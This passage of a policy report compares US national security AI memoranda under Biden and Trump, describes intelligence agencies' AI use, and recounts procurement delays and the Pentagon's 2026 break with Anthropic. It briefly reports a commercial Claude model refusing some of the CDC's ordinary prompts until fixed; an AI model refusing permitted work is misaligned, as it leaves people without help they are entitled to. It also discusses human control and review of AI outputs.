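Biden's priorities review mattered because it covered the documents used to decide what agencies collect. If a subject ranks low there, a general instruction to "prioritize" it may not lead agencies to assign many people or satellites to it. In the Action Plan, the White House told agencies to prioritize foreign frontier AI projects but didn't mention the ranking documents. The review was due in January 2025, so ODNI may have finished it before the plan came out, in which case the omission made little difference.

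That explanation works less well for the supply chain list, because ODNI had to keep it up to date "on an ongoing basis", not just complete it once. The AI Action Plan includes related measures, such as keeping adversaries' technology out of American AI infrastructure and watching for diverted chips. Neither requires ODNI to map the whole chain, from chipmaking equipment to data centers, and identify where a foreign power could do the most damage. NSPM-11 opens by promising a supply chain "that cannot be severed in times of conflict", but it doesn't assign any intelligence agency to find the weak points.

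The plan also had no deadlines for orders involving intelligence agencies, whereas NSM-25 had 14, ranging from 30 to 365 days. NSPM-11 has ten, all at 90 or 120 days. But nothing in its public text replaces the annual reports to the president, so a missed deadline might be harder to spot than under Biden's system.

### What Trump ordered in NSPM-11

NSPM-11 has four policy pillars. Under "adoption", agencies are to remove barriers and give staff the most advanced frontier models "without delay". Under "adaptation", they should normally adapt commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers and build their own only where security or the mission requires it. "Assurance" covers whether the systems work and stay under government control, including control over what a vendor can do to them. Under "accountability", commanders and agency heads are responsible for keeping the use of AI within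 the law.

The assurance pillar requires systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and the White House defined all four words. A controllable system, for instance, is one that people can monitor and correct. Biden's memorandum used "trustworthiness" without defining it, so on this point Trump's text offers testers more specific guidance.

Section 3(f) immediately rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance". That guidance almost certainly includes the governance framework that Biden published with NSM-25, because NSM-25 created it. The framework's replacement wasn't due for another 90 days. If ICD 505 survived, it still referred agencies to risk practices that Trump had just withdrawn.

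The calendar lists the dated orders that involve the DNI, the NSA or the wider Intelligence Community, with their public status in early December 2026. An order marked "unclear" has no established public status, but it isn't necessarily late.

| Due | Order | Responsible | Public product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 September 2026 | Governance policy for AI in national security systems (3(c)) | Committee on National Security Systems, budget office; IC agencies consulted | none apparent |
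| 3 September | Classified annex (3(d)) | not stated | none expected |
| 3 September | Roadmap for computing, with a test range (4(b)) | White House science adviser, budget office, with Defense, Energy, DNI, NSA | unclear; no duty to publish |
| 3 October 2026 | Faster procurement (4(a)) | Defense, DNI, heads of agencies with IC elements | unclear; may be internal |
| 3 October | Partnerships to protect American AI (4(c)) | Defense, Energy, DNI, NSA | unclear; may be private |
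| 3 October | Exchanges of data and models (4(f)) | DNI, Defense, Energy, NSA | unclear; may be internal |
| 3 October | Reserve of outside AI experts (5(b)) | personnel office, with Homeland Security; DNI and others consulted | none apparent |
| 3 October | AI curriculum (5(c)) | DNI, Defense | unclear; may be internal |
| 3 October | Strategy for risk and assurance, with baseline security practices (5(e)) | DNI, Defense, NSA | unclear; publication to follow White House review |
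| 3 October | Standard testing methods (5(f)) | Defense through NSA, DNI | unclear; publication only "where appropriate" |

The missing governance policy is the most important of these because it is supposed to replace Biden's framework. The Committee on National Security Systems has to write it with the budget office. Another order that June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12*, set out the committee's governance structure and the NSA director's role as National Manager for national security systems. The committee and the budget office may have finished the AI policy without publishing it. NSPM-11 doesn't require them to publish it, whereas Biden had told departments to publish their guidance as far as was feasible and appropriate.

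Several of the other orders would be easy to satisfy on paper. The personnel office only had to "initiate efforts" toward a reserve of outside experts, and Crowell & Moring pointed out that the White House hadn't explained how the reserve would work or whether contractors would feel pressure to take part. Officials could also meet the deadline for testing methods by submitting a draft to the White House.

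The Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons is a useful comparison, although neither the DNI nor the NSA is responsible for it. Its update was also due on 3 September. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* treated the update as pending over the summer, and no new version appears to have come out by early December. The department normally publishes this directive, so in this case the lack of a new version suggests a delay.

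Leadership turnover at ODNI is unlikely to have helped. Gabbard, Pulte and Clayton each ran the office for part of the 120 days, and Clayton took over only a month before the first deadlines.

### Procurement as a worked example

In 2024, Biden tried to change how intelligence agencies buy AI by changing the general federal purchasing rules. The Defense–ODNI working group was to advise the council that writes them. This was slow, because even if everyone met their deadlines, the council wouldn't have received the advice until 22 May 2025. The council could also have declined to act.

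The Action Plan does not mention the working group. Its main proposal on buying AI is a "procurement toolbox", run by the General Services Administration (the government's central purchasing agency), that would let any federal agency choose among several models and adapt them. The toolbox might help an intelligence agency with office software, but the proposal doesn't cover classified networks or secret contracts. The plan also calls for federal purchasing guidelines that limit contracts to developers whose language models are free of "top-down ideological bias", but neither the guidelines nor the toolbox gives ODNI a role.

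Trump gave ODNI a role again in section 4(a) of NSPM-11. The defense secretary, the DNI and the heads of agencies with intelligence elements had 120 days to review and update their own procurement processes. They were to bring in the most advanced models quickly, from more than one vendor, and close the gap between what is available to the public and to national security staff.

The new order is quicker because it doesn't need the regulatory council's agreement. It is also narrower, because an agency can shorten its own approval process but can't rewrite federal purchasing regulations. Any delay from those regulations will remain. The safety measures that Biden wanted in the purchasing rules are now split between the separate order on testing methods and contract terms, including the new vendor clauses.

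Trump kept much of the aim of Biden's procurement reform but not its institutions. Both presidents wanted faster purchasing from a wide range of suppliers.

### Continuity or a break?

Experts have disagreed along similar lines about NSPM-11 as a whole. Michael Horowitz, who helped write the Biden-era policies, found "more continuity than change" in the memorandum. His assessment appears with a separate one by Nguyen in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's AI center, told Breaking Defense that he didn't see the memorandum as "a dramatic break".

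Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described a decisive shift in priority from cautious governance to speed. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, objected to the loss of safeguards. Biden's framework prohibited some uses of AI, identified high-impact uses that needed extra scrutiny, and set minimum practices for managing risk. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argued that NSPM-11 does none of these things.

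The continuity reading fits the duties that help agencies obtain and run AI. NSPM-11 covers computing, hiring, training, procurement, shared systems, research on reliable AI and baseline cybersecurity. Of the 21 duties, 12 remain in some form. However, Horowitz's examples are mostly military, such as the chain of command and the autonomous weapons directive, so they are weaker evidence about intelligence agencies. The duties those agencies lost include the priorities review, the supply chain list and the annual reports.

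Small Wars Journal overstates the contrast between speed and caution. Biden also wanted faster purchasing and faster approval of AI systems, and four of the ten deadlines in the calendar are for governance, security or testing. The governance policy was due a month before the new procurement processes. But its rules can't protect anyone until they are written, and the deadline has passed without a public result.

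EPIC's criticism holds up better. The "restored" mark for the governance framework is the most generous in the table, because Trump restored only an order to write a policy. He didn't require the policy to ban anything or single out high-impact uses. EPIC wrote four days after the signing and didn't discuss section 3(c), which says the policy should be as consistent as appropriate with the rules for civilian agencies. Biden had given a similar instruction for his framework. A policy that listed banned uses and minimum practices would answer much of EPIC's objection, but for now the public record supports the objection.

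Vinh Nguyen, a former AI official at the NSA, gave a third view in his half of the joint article. He argued that Biden had sent the testing of frontier models through a civilian standards body, while Trump brought testing in-house and relied on contracts for assurance. NSPM-11 does leave out the civilian side, as it doesn't mention CAISI and the commerce secretary isn't among its addressees. But Nguyen's contrast doesn't distinguish between two kinds of testing. Biden put AISI in charge of unclassified tests for dangerous abilities but left tests of fitness for use to each agency. Trump's order for standard testing methods mainly concerns fitness for use, which was already tested in-house under Biden's policy. The order is new in trying to make agencies use common methods.

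Judging by the public texts, Trump kept most of Biden's program for getting AI into the agencies and removed most of the mechanisms for limiting its use and reporting on it. Horowitz also doubted whether people would trust this White House to carry out a policy of responsible AI use, which comparing the texts can't resolve.

### The classified annexes

Both presidents' memoranda came with secret orders, which could change several entries in the table. If Biden's annex ordered agencies to collect intelligence on foreign AI projects, page 6 of the Action Plan made public something they were already doing. The shift from guarding to collecting would then be partly a change in what the White House chose to publish.

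Trump's annex could likewise contain duties that seem to have disappeared, so outsiders can't tell whether the White House dropped them or made them secret. A president who wanted a map of the weak points in the AI supply chain might well order it in secret, because it would be useful to an enemy. The same goes for changes to intelligence priorities.

Trump presumably rescinded Biden's annex along with the rest of NSM-25 on 5 June 2026, since section 3(f) doesn't make an exception for it. He gave his administration until 3 September to issue a new one. During those 90 days, agencies may have had no presidential orders of this kind on the most sensitive AI work, unless Trump issued the new annex early or covered the gap with other classified instructions.

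## How far have intelligence agencies adopted AI, and how do they compare with rivals?

US intelligence agencies use AI for tasks that range from sorting intercepted messages to drafting reports. Officials have become more open about this, but they rarely give numbers. The latest public count of analysts using generative AI at a single agency seems to be the NSA's from July 2024, a year before the Action Plan. No agency appears to have published measurements of how much time AI saves its analysts or how it affects their accuracy. Even less is public about Chinese or Russian agencies, so outsiders can't rank the two sides with any confidence.

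### Where AI enters the work

In a hypothetical case, the NSA intercepts a phone call in which two people discuss a late shipment of machine parts to a foreign missile factory. Thousands of other recordings arrive the same day, in dozens of languages.

Intelligence agencies use software to transcribe calls, translate them and estimate how likely they are to matter. This kind of use predates ChatGPT-style tools. Fortune (2024) reported that the CIA already used AI for translation and for alerting analysts outside working hours when Linda Weissgold ran its analysis, before she retired in 2023. The alerts only told analysts to come in, because a description of the event would have been classified. The NSA now wants to use AI to sort far more of the data it collects, according to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026).

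An analyst still decides what a call means and whether to report it, but only if the software ranks the call high enough for someone to open it. The most important human decisions at this step therefore come earlier, when someone sets the cutoff and chooses how often to check a sample of the rejected calls.

If the analyst opens the call and wants to know more about the factory, one available tool is Osiris, a generative AI platform that the CIA built. *Agentic AI Use Cases in the IC* (Collins, 2026) reports that Osiris summarizes large amounts of open-source intelligence, meaning information from public sources, and that all 18 agencies use it. Secret holdings are probably harder to search, since the CIA is still in the middle of an "aggressive data sprint" to standardize its data and make it easier to find. At this step, the analyst chooses the question and decides which sources to believe.

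AI can also look for patterns across many records. In Operation Sable Spear in 2019, US intelligence used it on unclassified data to identify companies and people involved in Chinese fentanyl trafficking. Collins reported that Brian Drake, then the DIA's head of AI, said the work would have been impossible without AI. In the invented case, software might find that the same freight company appears in several suspicious shipments. The analyst would then have to decide whether the pattern points to a smuggling network or just a popular company.

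Drafting is the most sensitive step. Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said in April 2026 that AI would help draft key judgments, according to Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Key judgments are the main conclusions at the top of an intelligence assessment, and some readers read nothing else. Ellis also said the tools wouldn't do analysts' thinking for them, which is hard to reconcile with having them draft conclusions. An analyst given a finished sentence, such as "the factory will probably miss its production target", may polish the wording without asking whether the evidence supports a different conclusion.

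The CIA's planned tools would also compare drafts against tradecraft standards, the rules on how analysts should handle sources and uncertainty. But a draft can follow every rule on expressing uncertainty and still attribute to the phone call something that neither speaker said. To catch that error, a person or another program has to check the draft against the recording.

Normally a person then decides whether the report goes out, but the NGA has planned an exception. Frank Whitworth of the NGA said that by June 2026 the Maven Smart System, a military platform for combining and analyzing data, would start sending commanders intelligence that was "100 percent machine-generated", Tom's Hardware reported. People would choose in advance the template and the kinds of object the software looks for, but they would not take part in producing or distributing each report. Whitworth was describing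 a plan, and his remarks don't show whether the reports went out on schedule.

### What each agency has disclosed

The table separates tools that agencies have put to use from experiments and plans, as far as public statements allow.

| Agency | In use | Experimental or planned | Numbers disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA | translation, alerts, Osiris, a chatbot that imitates foreign leaders | AI "coworkers" for analysts, then teams of AI agents | more than 300 AI projects in 2025 |
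| NSA | long-standing AI tools; generative AI, described as a pilot in 2024 | Mythos for testing networks; faster sorting of collection | more than 7,000 analysts and about 170 projects in 2024 |
| NGA | computer vision for Maven | reports that no person handles | none for users |
| DIA | pattern-finding in the 2019 fentanyl case | automation of analysts' rote tasks | none |
| NRO | spacecraft testing, calibration, satellite operations | wider use in sorting imagery | none |
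| ODNI | staff chatbot, declassification | further uses, not specified | none |

The CIA's count of 300 projects is a poor measure of routine use, because a project could be a five-person trial or a tool used across the agency. Ellis also said that the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, but he gave no sign that this had become normal practice. He expected the "coworkers" to arrive over the coming years. Within a decade, he expected officers to manage teams of AI agents, which can carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

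The chatbot that imitates foreign leaders is further along. Analysts talk to it to get a sense of how those leaders think. Nover reported for GZERO Media in January 2025 that the CIA had spent two years on it, and Nand Mulchandani, then the agency's chief technology officer, said it was in production. That means analysts can use it, but it isn't evidence that the chatbot predicts what the real leaders will do.

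The CIA has also added a fourth pillar to its AI strategy. Lakshmi Raman, the agency's chief AI officer, said it covers the core work of analysis, collection, covert action and counterintelligence, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *CIA Adds Fourth Pillar to AI Strategy, CAIO Says*. Two of the earlier pillars covered adversaries' AI and the CIA's internal operations. The addition suggests that the agency wants to use AI in daily mission work as well as in support functions, though a strategy shows only what the agency intends to do.

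CIA Director John Ratcliffe gave a rare public account of the agency's attitude to risk at an Amazon conference in Washington on 30 June 2026. In the prepared text, CIA's *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (2026), he promised to "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct as we go". He mainly argued that the CIA can't wait for a risk-free way to adopt new technology because none exists. He also said he and other advisers to the president had discussed frontier models as something like "digital nuclear weapons".

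Ratcliffe didn't explain what makes a risk smart. Using a chatbot to summarize newspapers carries very different risks from using one to weigh a secret informant's reports, and his remarks cover both. He said AI adoption was already "widespread" and gave a figure for recent technology purchases, but not for the number of users. He was clearer about the role of people, saying that good intelligence needs good judgment and that only people can decide which path to take.

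He also described a reorganization. According to FedScoop's *CIA restructures tech, acquisition offices for the age of AI*, the Directorate of Digital Innovation became the Directorate of Mission Systems and gave up offensive cyber and open-source work to concentrate on cybersecurity, data and infrastructure. The aim is to get new tools to "every officer in every position". If the CIA manages this, everyone will have access, so the number of people with access will no longer be informative.

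Timothy Haugh, then director of the NSA, said that more than 7,000 of the agency's analysts had begun using generative AI over the previous year, according to Defense One's *More than 7,000 NSA analysts are using generative AI tools, director says* (2024). That count could include analysts who tried a tool only once. Haugh said staff feedback had been overwhelmingly positive, which suggests that they liked the tools but does not show that their reports improved. He identified ten of the agency's about 170 AI projects as ones it had to get right and treated the rest as room for experiment.

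Two years later, NSA officials were still talking mostly about the future. David Imbordino, who runs the agency's cybersecurity directorate, said in September 2026 that analysts would soon evaluate scattered pieces of information "much more quickly" than with current methods, which can take days or weeks. He didn't give a before-and-after comparison for any task.

Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said in August that the agency wanted access to every model on the market, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026). He wouldn't say which ones it already used. The New York Times had reported that the NSA was experimenting with Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities. The agency was using it to test the defenses of US military networks and to see how well it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian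 ones. The NSA's best-documented use of a frontier model is therefore in cyber operations, and outsiders can learn little from it about how the agency's analysts work.

The NSA is also reorganizing, with a new mission center for AI. The changes were due to begin in October 2026 and reach full operation in January 2027 (Collins, 2026, *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI*). Former NSA director Paul Nakasone thinks an overhaul is probably necessary, but he warned that its success would depend on execution and on a workforce under growing pressure from retirements (Otto, 2026, *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is 'probably needed'*). Retirements matter for AI because experienced analysts are most likely to notice when a fluent AI-written draft is wrong.

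The NGA has come closest to making AI part of its routine work. The agency took over Maven's imagery work in 2022, including the models that detect objects, while the Pentagon's AI office paid for the licenses and ran the text functions, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. In March 2026 the Pentagon ordered that all oversight of the system move to its AI office. Maven has since replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analyzing data, the Pentagon's AI chief told Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*. An organization can't easily go back to systems it has retired, so these replacements are better evidence of routine use than a user count.

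The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027 included more than $1.5 billion to expand access to Maven, DefenseScoop (2026) reported. Most of that money is for military users, so it doesn't measure adoption by intelligence agencies. The NGA now expects new recruits to have AI skills and is changing its training for existing staff, according to *AI skills are becoming part of the hiring baseline* (Novelly, 2026).

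The other agencies have disclosed less. James Adams, the DIA's director, wants machines to take over rote tasks so that analysts can concentrate on analysis, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China*. He didn't name a tool that does this. William Adkins, the NRO's deputy, said his agency uses AI to test spacecraft, calibrate equipment and speed up operations, and needs it to manage a growing fleet of satellites. Little of this involves analysis, but AI can change an agency a lot even if its analysts don't use chatbots.

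Tulsi Gabbard said while she was DNI that ODNI had used AI to help declassify documents and had given staff a chatbot. CIO Dive reported that she told an audience there was still "so much room for growth". She also mentioned uses in human resources, which might save money but are unlikely to change what the president learns about a foreign crisis.

### Why access is a poor measure

The largest numbers available are for the whole Defense Department, which was giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT and Grok in September 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to*, 2026). Two months earlier, the department's generative AI platform had almost 1.7 million users (Nextgov, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users*, 2026). If both numbers describe the same platform, more than a million of those workers were not yet users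 in July.

Even 1.7 million may overstate regular use, because a "user" could be anyone who has ever logged in. The number also includes soldiers, accountants and engineers, and it doesn't measure how many people at the NSA, NGA, DIA and NRO use the platform, or how many of them use it for intelligence work.

Measuring time saved takes more work than counting users. An agency could give two similar groups of analysts the same old cases, let only one group use the AI tool, and time both. The time would have to include checking the tool's output. Reviewers who didn't know which group wrote each report could then grade the reports for errors. The agency often knows what actually happened in old cases, so it could grade the conclusions as well as the prose.

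The White House recommended something similar for civilian work in the Action Plan. NIST would lead efforts to measure how much AI raises productivity "at realistic tasks" in fields such as healthcare, energy and agriculture. The plan recommends no such measurement for intelligence analysis, where mistakes can be just as serious and are much harder for outsiders to spot.

### The joint net assessments

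The plan calls for the intelligence agencies to contribute to joint net assessments of how far the United States and its rivals have adopted AI. In the same passage, the White House argued that the main bottleneck is slow adoption in large organizations rather than a shortage of models. If that is also true of spy agencies, a country with slightly worse models could get more out of AI than one with better models that few people use.

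The plan doesn't define "level of adoption". A useful comparison would probably measure how many people have access to AI, how often they use it, which tasks they now do differently, and whether the results are better. Access is the easiest of these to measure and results are the hardest, but the number of licenses alone can overstate adoption. An agency may buy a license for someone who works all day on a classified network where the tool isn't available. Someone else may have three licenses but use only one of them, to edit emails.

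Here is an invented example of two intelligence services with 10,000 analysts each. None of the numbers describes a real agency.

| Measure | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts with an account | 9,000 (90%) | 4,000 (40%) |
| Analysts who use it in a typical week | 1,800 (18%) | 3,000 (30%) |
| Incoming messages sorted with AI | 5% | 40% |
| Average time from intercept to report | 10 hours, down from 11 | 6 hours, down from 11 |
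| Reports that need correction | 2%, unchanged | 5%, up from 2% |

Service A has more than twice as many accounts as Service B, but 75% of Service B's account holders use the tool each week, compared with 20% at Service A. Service B has also changed more of its work and become much faster, but it now has to correct 50 reports in every 1,000, compared with 20 at Service A. Whether Service B is ahead overall depends on the job. Four hours might decide whether a warning of an attack arrives in time, but they make little difference to a study of a country's oil industry over the next decade.

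The example also shows how such results could guide adoption, the second half of the recommendation. If Service A bought accounts for its last 1,000 analysts and they used the tool at the same rate as their colleagues, it would gain about 200 weekly users. If it raised usage among current account holders from 20% to 40%, it would gain 1,800. So A should find out why so many account holders don't use the tool, and B should probably fix its errors before it expands. A comparison based on licenses would have suggested that A had little to do and that B should buy more accounts.

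Data on US use of AI would be more reliable than data on rivals' use. The United States can read its own computer logs, but it has to infer a rival's use from purchases, publications and secret sources. Because purchases show at most that a rival has access to AI, an assessment could end up comparing how much American analysts really use it with how much Chinese analysts could use it. That would make China look further ahead than it is, and an agency that wants a bigger AI budget has little reason to correct the mistake.

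It isn't publicly known whether Defense and the IC have produced one of these assessments since July 2025. The plan's phrase "regularly update" suggests that an earlier version existed, or that the drafters thought one did. Press accounts of 2026 remarks by DIA, NSA and CIA officials about rivals and AI didn't mention a finished comparison, but one would almost certainly be classified. NSPM-11 doesn't order an assessment, so it remains only a recommendation.

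The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment specialized in this kind of work. Andrew Marshall ran it from 1973 to 2015, and it was known for long-range comparisons with the Soviet Union and later China. In March 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office closed and its staff reassigned, but he also asked for a plan to rebuild it around the department's current priorities.

The White House published the Action Plan four months later and gave the AI assessments to the Defense Department without naming the office. It is unclear who in the department would do them. Other analysts can compare user numbers, but the office had experience with the harder task of judging what a difference between two countries would mean in a long competition.

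Public statements about rivals remain general. Adams said in August 2026 that adversaries were adapting, coordinating with one another and using new technology. GovCIO Media & Research described Iran, China, North Korea and Russia as sharing information on how to counter US operations. Kosiba said that the United States had everything in place to win. These statements don't include how many Chinese or Russian analysts use AI, or what they use it for, so they don't show whether either side is ahead.

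### Speed or caution

Ratcliffe argues for adopting AI quickly because waiting is also risky when adversaries won't wait. Adkins gave the more concrete reason that the NRO is looking for "more needles in bigger haystacks" and there aren't enough people to go through all the data. Even a mediocre tool may help if nobody would otherwise look at an image, as long as its false alarms don't take up all the time it saves.

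This reasoning doesn't carry over to the rest of the work. If AI didn't draft a key judgment, an analyst usually would, so the tool has to do better than the analyst. Ratcliffe's promise to "course correct" also depends on the agency noticing its mistakes. An agency that doesn't measure errors before and after it introduces a tool may not discover a problem until a bad report has influenced a decision.

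One reason for caution is that AI models make things up. In an interview in Fortune (2024), Mulchandani compared them to a drunk friend, useful for pushing people out of conventional thinking but not for precise work. He also warned of bias and narrow focus. Raman has raised other concerns, including tools that nobody can explain and "drift", where a model becomes less accurate as the world moves away from the data it was trained on. In intelligence, a rival has good reason to cause drift deliberately, for example by replacing the code words that a sorting tool has been trained to look for.

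Critics also doubt that the government is checking its AI systems enough. The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, reported in March 2026 that Hegseth had halved the staff of the Pentagon office that tests systems under realistic conditions, according to Tom's Hardware. The same article cites a CSIS estimate of 25% for the spread of errors in AI-assisted targeting, but targeting is a different task from analysis, so the estimate doesn't measure how often AI makes errors in analysis. The ACLU of Florida objects that the public knows little beyond a list of the NSA's uses of AI, including monitoring the agency's own analysts at work.

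Supporters of faster adoption can fairly reply that Mulchandani was describing the models of 2024, which were much weaker than today's. Their other reply, that people still review the output, is weaker. Kosiba said that humans would "double-, triple-check" what models produce, but he was talking about compliance with the law, which doesn't ensure that a report is accurate.

Review also gets harder as output grows. An analyst who used to write two reports a day and now approves twenty drafts has far less time for each, and less reason to look closely if the model is usually right. The Defense Department has already moved toward lighter supervision in selecting targets. Its revised principles would let AI take the first step while a person monitors it, according to a Bloomberg article in Insurance Journal (2026).

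The argument for adopting AI quickly is therefore strongest for sorting and translation, where agencies already leave much material unread and can check samples of what the software rejects. It is weakest for drafting conclusions, where errors are harder to spot and may reach the president.

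## What slows agencies in getting and using the best models?

Intelligence analysts usually can't use a new commercial model at work on the day it goes on sale to the public, because classified networks have no connection to the internet. In June 2026, Government Executive described a growing view inside the White House that security agencies were taking too long to adopt frontier AI. Some of the delay comes from security checks and a shortage of suitable computers. A dispute over contract terms also led the Defense Department to stop using Claude, one of the leading models, in 2026.

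### From release to a classified network

An agency needs a contract before it can use a commercial model. It can sign one with the AI company or get the model through a contractor whose platform it already uses. Going through a contractor can be faster. US intelligence and defense agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic didn't get its own agreement with the Pentagon's AI office until July 2025, for up to $200 million over two years.

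The commercial version of a model may not suit government work. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used a commercial version of Claude in 2025, and it refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. National security users have had a separate version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. If a company has to prepare a special version after each commercial release, agencies get the new model later than commercial customers do.

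Both the company and the model need security approval. The Defense Department vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, which allows a company to support classified projects. In June 2025, Claude also received certification at the "High" level of FedRAMP, the government's common program for checking cloud services, and at the Pentagon's Impact Levels 4 and 5. These certifications extend only to sensitive unclassified information. To run on a classified network, a model needs further authorization from the official responsible for that network, who accepts the remaining risk.

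Technicians then copy the model onto computers inside the isolated network. Limited computing power is probably a bigger obstacle than copying. A classified site has only the chips in the building, so it can't spread a surge in demand across many data centers as a commercial provider can. A very large model might run slowly there or serve only a few people at a time.

Even a Top Secret clearance doesn't give access to every file. Agencies keep their most sensitive material, such as one informant's reports, in compartments that only approved people may see. Suppose an analyst may read intercepted calls about a missile factory but not the reports of a spy who works there. If engineers train a model on both, its answer to an innocent question from the analyst might reveal the spy's information. It is safer to leave the spy's reports out of the training data and have separate software fetch them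 only for users with permission. But then someone has to connect the model to each compartment, with the consent of whoever controls it.

Updating a model means repeating much of this work. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California order, found that Claude models can't be patched like ordinary software. Anthropic has to train a new model to replace the old one. Cloud providers and the Defense Department then test the replacement, partly by giving it prompts that imitate real tasks and comparing its answers with human answers.

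Agencies publish little about how long any of this takes. Both figures in the table come from Lin's account of Anthropic's case, and other companies may have had very different experiences.

| Stage | Documented time | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | 3 months of emails about terms of use, without a deal | faster procurement (NSPM-11, 4(a)) |
| Vetting of the company | 18 months | none specific |
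| Authorization for a classified network | none public | rapid onboarding (4(a)) |
| Installation | none public | data center standards (Action Plan), computing roadmap (4(b)) |
| Access to compartmented data | none public | data exchanges (4(f)), in part |
| Updating | none public; each replacement needs new tests | rapid onboarding (4(a)), model exchanges (4(f)) |

An invented example shows how the delays add up. A cleared company with a contract releases a model on 1 January and a better one every two months after that. The agency needs 60 days for security tests, then 30 for installation, 45 to connect compartmented data and 15 to train staff. Analysts get the January model on 31 May, when the company has released two newer ones.

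The agency falls further behind if it starts on the next model only after finishing the first. It picks the May release, which reaches analysts on 28 October. On 27 October, they are still using the January model, which is four versions behind. If the company had also needed an 18-month clearance, it would have released nine more models before the agency could begin.

On these numbers, agencies would probably save more time by doing the steps at the same time than by cutting a few days from each. Trump's order of 2 June 2026 encourages developers to submit powerful models for a 30-day government review, and agencies could also use that review to start their own approval work before release.

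### Remedies for the delay

The Action Plan mainly addressed computing, by proposing standards for high-security data centers and more classified computing. Good standards might save time by letting several agencies use one approved design, but they might slow construction if they demand protections that few builders can supply. It isn't clear whether agencies have written the standards.

Under section 4(b) of Trump's NSPM-11, the White House computing roadmap should ensure adequate capacity for every part of the "national security enterprise", the memorandum's term for defense, intelligence and related agencies. It should include new high-security AI facilities and a test range for national security uses. The range, like the rest of the memorandum, depends on funding from Congress. The roadmap is due in September, and any new chips would still have to be installed in classified buildings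 after it is finished.

In section 4(a), the procurement order, Trump asked for "rapid onboarding" but didn't define "rapid". A useful target would be the number of days between a model's public release and its arrival on a Top Secret network, which agencies could report without revealing what analysts do with the model. Buying from several vendors also adds work because each model needs its own set of tests, but it gives an agency other models to use if it loses one.

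The exchanges in section 4(f) could avoid some repeated work. Agencies would share data and models across "enclaves", which are separately protected parts of a network. If the NSA has already tested a model, the DIA might be able to take a copy instead of starting again, provided the vendor's contract allows copying and the DIA trusts the NSA's tests. The exchanges would help little with a model trained on compartmented reports, because only people with access to those reports could receive it. The order also requires officials only to "initiate" the exchanges.

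### The break with Anthropic

Anthropic wrote looser rules for national security customers than for the public. By January 2026, its policy for Defense Department work allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. It still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Of the two bans, the one on surveillance is more relevant to intelligence agencies, particularly the NSA.

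In fall 2025, the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's generative AI platform. Officials wanted a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered an "any lawful use" clause for every department contract for AI services.

On 24 February, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic three days to agree, or he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without limits. Lin pointed out that these threats conflict, because the first implies that the company is a danger and the second that it is essential.

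Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments like Defense six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. He made the supply chain designation formal on 3 March. A day later, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

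The Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department's components, including the NSA, NGA, DIA and NRO, 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean article that cites the BBC, reported that the department had stopped using Claude by early October. The department had aimed for the end of August but found Claude built into too many systems. One was Maven, a data platform the NGA also uses, where Claude sorted and analyzed information. Removing an established model took about seven months, so an agency can't count on switching vendors quickly.

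The NSA's experience was less consistent. Lin cited April press reports that the agency was starting to use Anthropic's Mythos while its parent department was treating the company as a security risk. In June, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

The government's own export controls, rather than the supply chain dispute, may have been the direct cause of the cutoff. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that ten days earlier, Anthropic had said it would disable Mythos 5 and another model for all customers because of those controls. Baton Rouge Post's *US spy agency loses access to key AI tool*, which relays a New York Times report, also puts the cutoff after the export restrictions. It isn't clear when, or whether, those parts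 of the NSA got Mythos 5 back.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because the department had relied on two different laws. In California, Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on 26 March and ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also found that Anthropic didn't fit the legal definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary. But she said the department was free to choose another vendor.

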